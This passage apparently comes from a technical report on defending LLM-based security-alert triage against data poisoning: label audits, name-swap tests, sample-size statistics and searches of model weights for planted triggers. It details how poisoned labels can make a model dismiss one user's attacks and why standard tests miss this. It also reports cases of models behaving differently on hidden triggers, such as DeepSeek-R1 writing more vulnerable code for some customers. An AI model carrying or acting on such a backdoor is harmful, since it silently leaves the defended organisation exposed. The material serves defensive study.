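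The SOC can record who or what set each label and whether that person opened the evidence. It can then leave out bulk closures and machine verdicts and have a second analyst re-examine some of the rest. That analyst should sample each source separately. If the backup server's 400 alerts are 1% of all closed alerts, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including any of the four attacks. Reviewing 100 of the server's own alerts raises the chance to 69%. The second analyst may also think of the server as noisy and repeat the mistake, so it helps to hide the source's name during the review.

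### An insider or supplier with write access

Analysts, data engineers and outside companies that handle alerts for a SOC can often change verdicts as part of their job, so they could add biased examples without breaking in. The NSA recommends an append-only record of the data, in which nobody can erase earlier entries, and a digital signature from each person who makes a change. The training program should check the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the team should stop training and audit the whole database.

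These measures catch someone who alters the data secretly, but not an authorised analyst who enters and signs 100 wrong verdicts. Requiring a second person to approve any change from malicious to benign makes this harder, but an analyst who gives the first verdict on an alert doesn't need to change anything. The signatures let the team count wrong labels by analyst. If one person set nearly all of a source's wrong labels, the team knows whom to ask, but habit is the more likely cause if the whole shift set them.

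Good records also help after a failure. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack discovered in use back to the training examples that caused it. This requires the exact data the model learned from, which version control preserves even if the data set later changes. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, includes version control for data sets among its measures.

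Someone who controls the training program can bias the model without changing the labels. The Dropout Attack, which NIST lists among supply-chain threats, manipulates the random choices made during training so that the model does worse on chosen classes. A data audit would not detect this, so the team would also have to check who can change the training code.

### Counting labels by source

The data sets that Karlsen and Eilertsen made for the Alice experiment show what a label audit can find. The last column of the table is a calculation for the same 100 mislabelled alerts in a clean set 100 times as large, assuming that Alice had no correctly labelled attacks in the clean data.

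| Share labelled benign | Clean set | Poisoned set | Same poison, 100 times more clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 85.0% | 86.4% | 85.0% |
| All alerts with malicious content | 0 of 150 | 100 of 250 (40%) | 100 of 15,100 (0.7%) |
| Alice's alerts with malicious content | none in the set | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Other users' alerts with malicious content | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 15,000 |

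The overall share of benign labels rises by only 1.4 points in the smaller set, a difference that could arise by chance between batches of 1,000 alerts, and it hardly changes in the larger set. Among attacks alone, the labels show a serious problem in the smaller set, but the 0.7% in the larger set could be mistaken for ordinary carelessness. The counts by source are equally striking in both sets. They matter in the larger set too, because the OATML results suggest that a fixed number of poisoned examples can still work when there is far more clean data.

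The difficult step is deciding which alerts have malicious content, since the auditor can't rely on the labels under examination. In the Alice data the process name is enough. In real data, the auditor can start with alerts that the SOC later tied to a confirmed intrusion and alerts involving tools that are rarely harmless, such as password stealers. For the rest, the auditor can compare alerts that set off the same detection rule. If analysts closed 60% of a rule's alerts overall but all of those from one server, that server's alerts are worth rereading.

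The auditor should repeat the count for users, devices, services and file paths, because any of them could hold the trigger. A trigger might also combine two fields, such as one user on one server. If that user also has many correctly labelled attacks on other machines, a count by user alone would hide most of the pattern.

The count is less informative when a source has few attack alerts. Suppose analysts mislabel 2% of attacks at random. A source with two attack alerts would then have both labelled benign once in 2,500 cases, so a company with 5,000 such sources should expect two false alarms. With three attack alerts per source, the chance falls to one in 125,000. Real mistakes cluster because the same analyst often handles related alerts, so there would be more false alarms than this. Rereading the alerts from a few dozen flagged sources is still a small effort compared with the harm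 that training on them unchecked could do.

Automatic cleaning can miss this pattern. One early method that NIST describes leaves out a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. But if the team takes its validation alerts from the same poisoned set, those alerts contain the same error, and learning to dismiss Alice's attacks raises the measured accuracy. Outlier detection also has trouble, because each of Alice's alerts looks normal and only the combination of content, source and label is odd. The audit has to cover the whole training set, since a part that does nothing by itself can plant a backdoor when combined with other data.

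### Why an approved scanner looks the same

Many companies run a vulnerability scanner, a program that probes their own machines for weaknesses. Its probes resemble an intruder's and set off the same rules. If analysts correctly closed all 100 alerts caused by the scanner and escalated all 150 similar alerts from elsewhere, the audit would show 100 of 100 closed for the scanner and 0 of 150 for the rest, the same figures as for Alice in the poisoned set.

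A better statistic would not solve this, because backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack, according to a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that NIST cites. "Close the scanner's alerts" is a natural feature, and a model learns it from labels the same way it learns to ignore Alice. The difference is that someone with the authority to approve the scanner's activity did so.

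The SOC therefore needs to record who approved the exception, why, what activity it covers and when it ends. The approver should be someone other than the analyst who labels the alerts, or one insider could supply both the wrong labels and the excuse for them. The record also helps the SOC notice when an exception has become too broad. For example, approval to probe web servers every Sunday night doesn't cover a password-stealing tool on the scanner itself.

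Training an exception into a model is risky even when the exception is valid. An intruder who takes over the scanner benefits from the exception, and the model may keep applying it after the company retires the scanner and gives its name to another machine. OWASP recommends keeping user-supplied information in a database that can be changed without retraining. In triage, this would mean leaving the scanner's alerts out of the training set and storing the exception in a list, where it can expire or be withdrawn within minutes.

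### Earlier poisoning of spam filters and malware classifiers

Researchers were poisoning security software long before it used language models. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Nelson and colleagues later attacked a spam filter by sending it spam full of words common in legitimate email, so that it began to block real messages. Both attacks damaged the whole system, which ordinary performance figures usually reveal.

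Later attacks were more selective. In a study by Severi and colleagues, the attacker could supply harmless-looking files but not choose their labels, as on platforms where antivirus products label whatever people submit. The poisoned files taught malware classifiers to accept malicious programs that contained a small trigger. Two standard cleaning methods, developed on images, failed to stop the attack. Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor for Android malware classifiers, was designed to protect only the attacker's malware. The classifier would still catch other people's malware, so its detection rate would look normal. The equivalent in alert triage would be a model that dismisses only one attacker's attacks.

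Subpopulation poisoning, described by Jagielski and colleagues, is closest to the Alice case. It targets every example that shares certain features and, for text and tables, uses wrong labels. The attack needed only a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the size of the targeted group. This fits the earlier argument that what matters for a real user or server is the share of its own attack alerts that are mislabelled. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, no defence can fully prevent such attacks.

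All of this work predates 2025. Research has since moved to language models, including Karlsen and Eilertsen's alert classifiers (2025) and Bowers and colleagues' safety classifiers (2026). Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that both poisoned data sets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run malicious code. Defences have been slower to follow, and NIST notes that most were designed for image classifiers and backdoors with a fixed pattern.

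### Known incidents

No public report appears to describe a SOC whose language model learned from poisoned data to dismiss alerts from a source. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the victim would see fewer alerts and no error message, and an investigation of a missed intrusion might well stop at the model's wrong verdict without tracing it to the training labels.

NIST reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter and get malicious messages past it. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. Both of these older systems updated continuously on data that outsiders sent. A SOC that retrains every month on its latest verdicts has the same weakness, though poisoned examples take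 longer to have an effect.

NCSC-NZ says that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data and that research from 2025 found several victims. It doesn't name the victims or describe what happened, so the claim is hard to assess.

### What official guidance recommends

The 2025 documents give broadly similar advice. OWASP recommends tracking where data came from and how it has changed, vetting suppliers, restricting access to unverified sources and testing models with simulated attacks. NIST, in a taxonomy that also reviews defences, calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests access controls, data cleaning and proof of origin. NSA gives the most detailed instructions on signatures, hashes and storage. OWASP and NCSC-NZ recommend a bill of materials, and NCSC-NZ's 2026 guidance also advises testing external data on isolated systems.

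OWASP has since replaced its 2025 list with a new edition, released on 4 August 2026 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows that data and model poisoning moved from fourth place to fifth. In OWASP's announcement (2026), one sponsor describes the new list as the first edition to weigh experts' rankings against a large body of incident data. Poisoning that nobody notices can't appear in such data, so we can infer little from the lower rank about the danger to triage.

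Some general advice needs adapting when the bias concerns a single source. OWASP suggests monitoring the training loss for signs of poisoning. If a competent model gives one of Alice's attacks a 5% chance of being benign, the loss on that alert is 3.0 if it is wrongly labeled benign and 0.05 if it is labeled correctly. But 100 such mislabeled alerts among 100,000 raise the average loss by only about 0.003. The team would need to calculate the loss separately for each source, early in training, before the model has learned the wrong labels.

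NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes in a model's performance suggest normal drift, meaning gradual change in the data, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. But a model may suddenly learn a rule about one user without its overall performance ever changing enough to notice. A habit among analysts can also build up slowly and still leave a server unprotected.

NSA suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers a small number of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This is the least suitable advice for triage. Adding clean data can help with errors spread across all sources, but it can backfire against a rule tied to one name, as it did in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. The useful examples to add are correctly labelled attacks from the affected source, which a SOC can often get by relabelling alerts it already has.

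Methods for tracing where each label came from are also less mature than the guidance might suggest. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose current version covers research up to May 2026, still lists data provenance and traceability among the open problems. But a SOC with a few thousand training alerts could do most of the checks described here with a spreadsheet that records the labeller, the date and the reason for each verdict.

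## Testing a triage model for dismissal that depends on the source

A label audit can miss wrong labels, and a SOC that downloads a fine-tuned model usually has no labels to audit. In either case, the SOC can test the finished model before relying on it. It can start with the easiest check, which is to compare the model's accuracy with that of a program that always answers "benign" and count each kind of error. If the model passes, the SOC can then give it known attacks under every user's name to see whether any name changes the verdict.

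### Accuracy against a constant answer

Both poisoned models in the Alice experiment scored 82.7%, below the 85% that a program would score by always answering "benign". A team that knew the share of harmless alerts could have rejected both models from that score alone.

A score above this baseline is necessary but not sufficient. The best of the five GPT-4.1 investigators that Tsegai and colleagues first compared produced roughly these verdicts, according to its published recall and F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall):

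| | Called malicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|
| 225 attack alerts | 134 | 91 |
| 1,022 harmless alerts | 1 | 1,021 |

The investigator dismissed 40.4% of the attacks, but two other measures looked respectable. Its accuracy was 92.6%, more than ten points above the 82.0% for a constant answer, and 91.8% of the alerts it closed were harmless. In a SOC where only 1% of alerts come from attacks, the same error rates would make 99.6% of the closed alerts harmless, even though the model would still miss the same share of attacks.

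The SOC should therefore set a limit on the false-dismissal rate before it sees any results, and read that rate from the row of real attacks. Even this limit is unlikely to catch a model that dismisses only Alice's attacks.

### Why an ordinary test set misses one user

Suppose the test set has 150 malicious alerts and the company has 2,000 users. If the alerts are spread evenly across users, the set contains an average of 150/2,000 = 0.075 malicious alerts per user, and there is about a 7% chance that it contains any of Alice's. If it contains one and the model dismisses it, the team sees one extra miss among 150.

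A much larger test set of the same kind would hardly help. If a model dismisses 20% of most users' attacks and all of Alice's, its overall false-dismissal rate is 20.04%. To average seven attacks per user, the SOC would need 14,000 real attacks, and these tend to concentrate on a few accounts.

A backdoor can have little effect on a simple image classifier's accuracy on clean images. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoor poisoning changed accuracy on clean images of handwritten digits by at most 1.15 percentage points, while the trigger worked nearly every time. On images of clothing, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a classifier with a fifth of its training data poisoned.

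*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, explains that a model with a backdoor looks normal because clean test data doesn't contain the trigger. If the trigger is a real user's name, such as Alice's, it may appear in hundreds of test alerts, but nearly all of them are harmless, and "benign" is the right answer for those. The test set lacks alerts that name Alice in an attack, so the SOC has to create them.

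### Changing only the source

In a swap test, the SOC takes attack alerts with labels it trusts and runs each one through the model repeatedly, changing only the source user. It then calculates a false-dismissal rate for each user. The new name has to replace the old one everywhere, including in search results, and the test should run in the live pipeline with the live prompt.

The idea is older than language-model triage. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) swapped identity words such as "gay" and "straight" in a sentence and required that a classifier's output change by no more than a set amount. Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing and use it when they don't know the correct output but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study that applied 36 rules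 of this kind to three language models in about 560,000 tests.

Unlike most of these testers, a SOC knows the right answer, since a password-stealing tool is an attack even when it runs on Berg's machine. The SOC needs that knowledge because a model that calls every alert benign would pass a test that only checked for consistency across users.

Comparing the per-user rates within the model controls for the difficulty of the alerts, because every user gets the same ones. The SOC can also compare the rates with those of a reference model, made by fine-tuning the same base model on labels the SOC has rechecked. If both models dismiss Alice's attacks unusually often, the base model may already react to her name. If only the new model does, the cause is probably its fine-tuning. The reference also helps when a model does badly for every user, as Qwen did in the Alice experiment even after clean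 training.

The choice of alerts also affects the results. Canale trained a 4-billion-parameter model on data that excluded ten types of attack. After one pass through the data, the model wrongly closed 11% of alerts about familiar types and 36% of alerts about the excluded ones. A swap test that uses only familiar attacks would underestimate the normal dismissal rate, so the test should also include types the model has not trained on.

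The test alerts must also stay out of the fine-tuning data. In *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common errors in security research with language models, Evertz, Risse and colleagues added a fifth of a test set to a vulnerability detector's training data. This raised the detector's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With a label-only model, the team can compare probabilities as well as verdicts. If Alice's name raises the probability of "benign" from 2% to 30%, the model still flags the alert, but the name clearly has an effect. The team has to take this probability from the label token, not from a confidence score the model writes in its answer. Canale's fine-tuned models wrote a confidence of 0.9 in every answer because every training example had contained that figure.

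### Swap tests of other models

There appears to be no published swap test of a poisoned triage model. The nearest test concerns programs that look for security flaws in code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed eight language models the same code with different statements about its author. One pair of statements contrasted a principal security engineer with a newly hired junior developer, and another a long-time contributor with a first-time one. The C and C++ part of the test used 435 vulnerable pieces of code and 435 harmless counterparts.

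Llama 3.3 found 45.85 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities when a first-time contributor was described as the code's author. Its false-alarm rate also rose by 44.59 points, so the description made it flag more code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The experiment used ordinary models that had not been fine-tuned for it. A gap in a swap test is therefore evidence that the source affects the verdict, but not that someone poisoned the model.

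Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of only 0.73 points between the engineer and the junior developer, but it missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the engineer was the author and 15 others only when the junior developer was. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding numbers were 5 and 23. Shahriar and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which uses only the items whose verdict changed and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. That probability is about 70% for Claude's split and less than 0.1% for GPT-5.2's. A SOC that compares verdicts alert by alert would notice both patterns, while one that compares only average rates could miss Claude's.

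Some changes happen without any swap, because many models don't give the same answer every time. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write 982,656 summaries of résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. They ran each version twice under the same name to measure how much the summaries varied by chance. Between groups of names, the average length of the summaries differed by at most 0.71 tokens, and their average tone hardly differed. The differences were concentrated in a small number of extreme cases. A SOC should therefore look at the few users who are worst affected, not at the average over a department.

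CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by varying details about the customer that should not have affected the code. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 customer descriptions and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without a trigger and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet.

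Each description had only 250 responses. If the baseline had the same number, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, so a few such gaps among 120 comparisons would be unsurprising. CrowdStrike found significant effects for several related political terms, which is better evidence than the single figure. A SOC that tests 2,000 names would see more gaps caused by chance.

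Two other results suggest that labels and context affect models' judgements. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), language models scored a strong network defence 0.98 points higher on average when it was named "optimal defender", and 0.44 points lower when it was named "poor defender". *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews name-swap studies of hiring, which have conflicting results. In one study, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. This result supports testing the triage model with its full live prompt.

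### How many alerts each user needs

The simplest rule is to investigate any user whose attacks the model always dismisses. Each user needs enough alerts that this would rarely happen by chance.

Let *d* be the normal false-dismissal rate and *n* the number of malicious alerts tried under each name. If the verdicts are independent, the model dismisses all *n* alerts of a normal user with probability *d*ⁿ. Among 2,000 normal users, the expected number of false alarms is

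2,000 × *d*ⁿ.

To keep this below 0.05, or one false alarm in twenty full tests, *d*ⁿ must be below 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025. Taking logarithms, and remembering that the logarithm of *d* is negative, gives

*n* > ln(0.000025) / ln *d*.

The numerator is −10.60. At the clean Llama's rate of 20%, ln *d* is −1.61 and *n* must exceed 6.6, so seven alerts are enough. At the clean Qwen's rate of 71%, ln *d* is −0.342 and *n* must exceed 30.9, so 31 alerts are enough.

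| Normal false-dismissal rate | Alerts per user | Expected false alarms | Model calls | Time at 0.33 seconds a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 0.026 | 14,000 | 1.3 hours |
| 71% | 31 | 0.049 | 62,000 | 5.7 hours |

These times are for one machine that handles one alert after another. Even the longer test fits into a night.

The rule works only if the planted bias is nearly complete. If the model dismisses 90% of Alice's attacks, there is a 48% chance that it dismisses all seven, so the test misses the bias about half the time. Adding alerts makes the rule worse at finding a partial bias, because a single correct verdict is enough for the model to pass. With 31 alerts, the test misses the bias 96% of the time.

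A threshold below 100% solves this. With a normal dismissal rate of 20%, the SOC can try 15 alerts per user and investigate anyone with 11 or more dismissals. The expected number of false alarms is then 0.025, and the test finds a user with a 90% dismissal rate about 99% of the time. It takes 30,000 calls, or 2.75 hours. At a normal rate of 71%, a similar test needs about 150 alerts per user and more than a day, because 90% is much closer to the normal rate. A poor detector therefore takes much longer to check for bias, which is another reason to reject it at the first step.

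Dividing the tolerated 0.05 by the number of users is the standard Bonferroni correction for testing many things at once. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg. Whichever the SOC uses, the correction has to cover all 2,000 users, including those who looked fine.

The calculation also assumes that misses happen at random, but a model tends to miss the same alerts whoever the user is. If everyone gets the same seven alerts, the test produces no false alarms when the model always catches one of them, but flags the whole company when it always misses all seven. The SOC can avoid these false alarms by first running the alerts under a few dozen invented names and dropping any alert that the model nearly always dismisses, since it can't reveal anything about a real user.

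Easy alerts need fewer repeats. If the model dismisses an alert only 1% of the time, three alerts of that kind per user would meet the same target. But a weak bias may change the verdict only on harder alerts, so a good set contains both kinds.

### What no dismissals in 300 trials means

Suppose the model flags all 300 malicious alerts in a test. Its true false-dismissal rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no dismissals in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

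(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", the 95% upper bound for 300 trials is 1%.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and recommends checking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, so each subgroup needs its own count.

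In triage, the subgroups are users. If the 300 alerts were spread over many users, the 1% bound applies only to their average, so the model could still dismiss every one of Alice's attacks. To get the same bound for each of 2,000 users, the SOC would need 600,000 calls, which take 55 hours. If it tests seven alerts per user and the model dismisses none of a user's alerts, the bound for that user is 35%. This shorter test can find a near-total backdoor, but it can't rule out a moderate bias toward dismissing a user's attacks.

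*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report such results. It points out that a reported "0%" may not mean that no failure occurred if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor a rounding rule. Repeated attempts at one task also can't simply be counted as independent trials.

Swap tests reuse alert templates, so their trials are not independent. A team might put 30 names into each of ten malicious alerts and count 300 trials. But if the model recognises Mimikatz.exe in an alert with one name, it will probably recognise it in the same alert with another. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a group of questions whose scores always agree carries as much information as a single question.

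The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, estimates how much information is lost. For groups of *m* trials with a correlation *ρ* within each group, the number of trials has to be divided by

1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1).

With ten templates and 30 names each, this gives:

| Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound after no dismissals |
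|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The last two bounds come from the exact equation, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials. The table is approximate, since the design effect describes the uncertainty of an average, not of a zero count. Still, 300 trials built from ten templates may be weak evidence about a kind of attack the templates don't cover.

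Reusing the same alert templates for every name allows a fairer test of whether Alice's name changes the verdict. Reuse becomes a problem when the team claims that the result holds for attacks in general. To support that claim, the team should base its sample size on the number of templates rather than the number of calls, and adding templates helps more than adding names.

Published benchmarks have this weakness too. Of the 225 attack alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors. Their error margins treat the alerts as independent, so the margins are probably too narrow. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrections for grouped data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that error margins based on the normal distribution fail on small test sets, and considers a Bayesian method that models the groups directly.

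Failures can depend on the details that fill a template. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that the errors of very reliable models on maths problems clustered on particular inputs. Some templates produced no errors in 100,000 trials. A team should therefore vary the process name, path and command line within each template, as well as the user.

### Choosing further fields to vary

The trigger may be in a field other than the user name. A field is worth testing if it appears in the prompt and a careful analyst wouldn't close an attack alert because of that field alone. Hosts, service accounts, file paths, parent processes and network domains often qualify. Fields where the label audit found a value with only benign labels should be tested first.

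*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) offers a useful design. Models judged whether two records describe the same thing, and the study changed the records in seven ways, one at a time. On one data set, hiding the names changed 60.6–68.8% of verdicts in six of nine combinations of model and prompt. None of the other changes affected more than 7%. One of them, shuffling the order of the information, was a negative control, which should make no difference.

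A SOC can use the same control by shuffling the fields of an alert. If that changes as many verdicts as swapping names does, the name swaps show only that the model is unstable. The SOC also needs a positive control to confirm that the test can find a bias. It can run the test on a copy of the model deliberately trained to dismiss one invented user's attacks.

Some swaps change what the alert means, for example when the new user is a security tester with permission to run the tool. *From Untestable to Testable* warns that changing an input can accidentally alter its meaning, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes that some false alarms are unavoidable. It helps to swap users only with others in similar roles, and to have an analyst read the flagged alerts before anyone blames the model.

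### Triggers that the swap test misses

A test that tries each user and host in the directory can't find a trigger that isn't listed there, such as a default account that appears only when someone installs new software, or an account that an intruder creates later. The SOC can add old accounts, common default names and different spellings of current names to the test. Searching for arbitrary triggers is a separate and harder task.

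Testing every combination of fields quickly becomes impractical. With 2,000 users and 3,000 hosts there are six million pairs, and testing each with seven alerts would take one machine about 160 days. If the SOC tests only the pairs in its logs, and each user appears on three hosts, 6,000 pairs remain and the test takes under four hours. But this shorter test misses new pairs, such as the one created when an intruder moves from Alice's laptop to a server she has never used.

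A planted behaviour may also depend on a date. The model has no clock, so a date can act as a trigger only if it appears in the prompt or in search results. The team can repeat part of the test with later dates, but it can't try every date with every user. Giving the model only the weekday and time, in both the prompt and the search results, removes most of this risk. The "sleeper agents" that Karlsen and Eilertsen want to study would be even harder to find, since the team would have to guess the code word.

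The test can detect learned dismissal only in the kinds of alert it contains. If a model has learned to dismiss Alice's login alerts but not her process alerts, a test with only process alerts will miss the problem. Each important kind of alert therefore needs its own sample for each user, which multiplies the number of test alerts required.

### Telling an approved exception from a fault

A swap test may flag the company's vulnerability scanner just as it flags Alice. If the SOC has no current approval on record for the scanner's activity, the result counts as a fault until someone can explain it.

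Even if the record is valid, the model may have learned a wider exception than the SOC approved. The team should test it on two groups of alerts that name the scanner as their source. One group contains probes that the record allows, and the other contains attacks that it doesn't, such as a password stealer or a login from an unfamiliar country. The model is following the approved exception if it dismisses only the first group. If it also dismisses the second, anyone who takes over the scanner can launch attacks from it and the model will dismiss the alerts.

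If the SOC keeps its exceptions in the detection rules, as Canale's simulation did, the team doesn't have to make this distinction, because any dismissal by the model that depends on the source is a fault.

### When to repeat the test

When a model passes a test, the result applies only to that version of the model in that pipeline. Evertz and colleagues ran the same hate-speech detector on several versions of GPT-4. One version found 82.05% of the hateful posts and another found 41.03%. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, also changed how well open models resisted attacks. Of the 72 security papers they reviewed, 53 did not identify their models precisely enough for others to repeat the work.

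A SOC should therefore record the exact weights, quantisation, prompt and software with each result, and repeat the test when any of these change. Every newly trained model needs its own test, even if the training method is the same. In six reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, Canale produced models that closed from 43% to 86% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types.

New users and machines also need testing, because a trigger can be a naming pattern that matches an account created after the last test. At 15 alerts per account, this takes about five seconds for each new employee. The rest of the directory doesn't need retesting unless the model has changed.

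## Searching a finished model for a planted trigger, and repairing it

A SOC that downloaded its model and has no access to the training data can also search the weights for a trigger that its swap tests didn't cover. Published search methods find some planted triggers, but none can show that a model has no trigger. Several repair methods greatly weaken backdoors, but most need clean data that the SOC could use to train a replacement.

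### Eight hundred poisoned models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of trigger search so far in *ToxScreen*. They planted backdoors in about 800 models, starting from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a clean control for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples. In their scenario, the searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

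In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain that the searcher has to know which behaviour to look for. Every language model follows countless harmless conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish, and a search for any conditional behaviour would mostly find these. A SOC can easily name the behaviour it fears, which is a "benign" verdict on a real attack.

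One of the four planted behaviours is close to alert triage. The model reads a prompt and labels it "safe" or "unsafe", and the poisoned examples label harmful prompts "safe" when they contain the trigger. The table gives the result for the strongest trigger in each model:

| Model | Harmful prompts labelled "safe", no trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1% | 100% |
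| OLMo 3 7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 96% |

Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are at opposite ends of the range of success rates here, belong to the two model families in the Alice experiment. A different backdoor, which stops a model from refusing harmful requests, had an 82% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, the highest of the six models, so Llama 3.1 8B isn't resistant to backdoors in general. A SOC therefore can't tell from the model family whether a model will learn wrong labels. Llama's 15% rate here also weakens the assumption that the poisoned Llama in the Alice experiment had learned a targeted rule, although the training differed too much for a direct comparison.

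Another backdoor made models write negatively about one famous businessman. The trigger was a prompt about him, with no added code word, which resembles a rule about one user. The backdoor worked in all six models, in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him. The rate was 63% for Qwen3 4B and 97% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Trying candidates one at a time

The simplest search is a token look-up. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

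The team had two advantages that a real auditor would lack. It added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and it inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only 19% of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary would cover every one-token trigger, but there are about 16 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and many user names are longer than two tokens.

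The look-up is also slow. With 150 prompts per candidate, 24,000 candidates need 3.6 million model calls, 120 times as many as a swap test of 2,000 users with 15 alerts each. At the same speed, one machine would need about two weeks. A SOC should therefore start with the names in its directory and logs, and search the vocabulary only if it has another reason to distrust the model.

### Why a hit is not proof

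On the Qwen3 4B safety classifier, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. An auditor who tested only one suspicious word would have seen it change the label from "unsafe" to "safe" and might have reported a backdoor, even though almost any other word would have done the same.

The training data may explain this result. The same harmful prompts had the label "unsafe" on their own and "safe" with the trigger added. If no example had a different token in the trigger's place, the model could have learned that any addition means "safe". Triage data is less likely to produce this fault, because every alert has some name in its user field and the contrast examples put other names there. But the result shows why a test of Alice's name also needs invented names as controls.

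The same problem hid some triggers completely. So many ordinary tokens flipped the OLMo classifier's labels that the planted trigger ranked 23rd, and the trigger for the refusal backdoor in Qwen3 4B ranked 345th. Both results would still have been useful to an auditor, since a classifier that changes its verdict in response to a random token is unfit for use whether or not someone poisoned it. For three of the other classifiers, the planted trigger flipped 83% to 100% of labels, and the matched clean model had no comparable outlier.

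### Why gradient search failed

A program can search for a trigger using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, instead of trying candidates at random. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with a short, arbitrary string of tokens and repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the unwanted answer more likely. Hughes and colleagues tested three methods of this kind, and none ever recovered a planted trigger.

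The searches found strings that produced the behaviour, but these were generic jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety training without any backdoor. The search gives full credit to any string that works, and there are many more jailbreaks than planted triggers, so it usually reaches a jailbreak first. One version that also rewarded strings for weakening the model's internal refusal signal found more effective jailbreaks but still no triggers.

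Qin, Hua and colleagues got similar results with triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement about the current year, rather than by a fixed string. They knew the planted behaviour and tried to work backwards from the model's internal activity to what set it off. This succeeded on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between a planted trigger and a jailbreak. They calculated a score for how strongly the model's activity on a prompt points towards refusal, and measured how much the score's dependence on the model's weights changes when the input changes slightly. This sensitivity is large when the model refuses a harmful prompt. It drops when the prompt contains a planted trigger, seemingly because the trigger routes the computation around the weights responsible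 for refusal. It drops much less with most jailbreaks.

Each candidate's score is the measure with the candidate in the prompt, divided by the measure without it. When the team kept only candidates that often produced the behaviour and scored at most 0.80, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, while the results use 0.80. If the team chose 0.80 after seeing the results, the separation will probably be worse on new models. In Hughes and colleagues' post, a search based on this measure recovered only 42% of the triggers, though gradient search recovered none.

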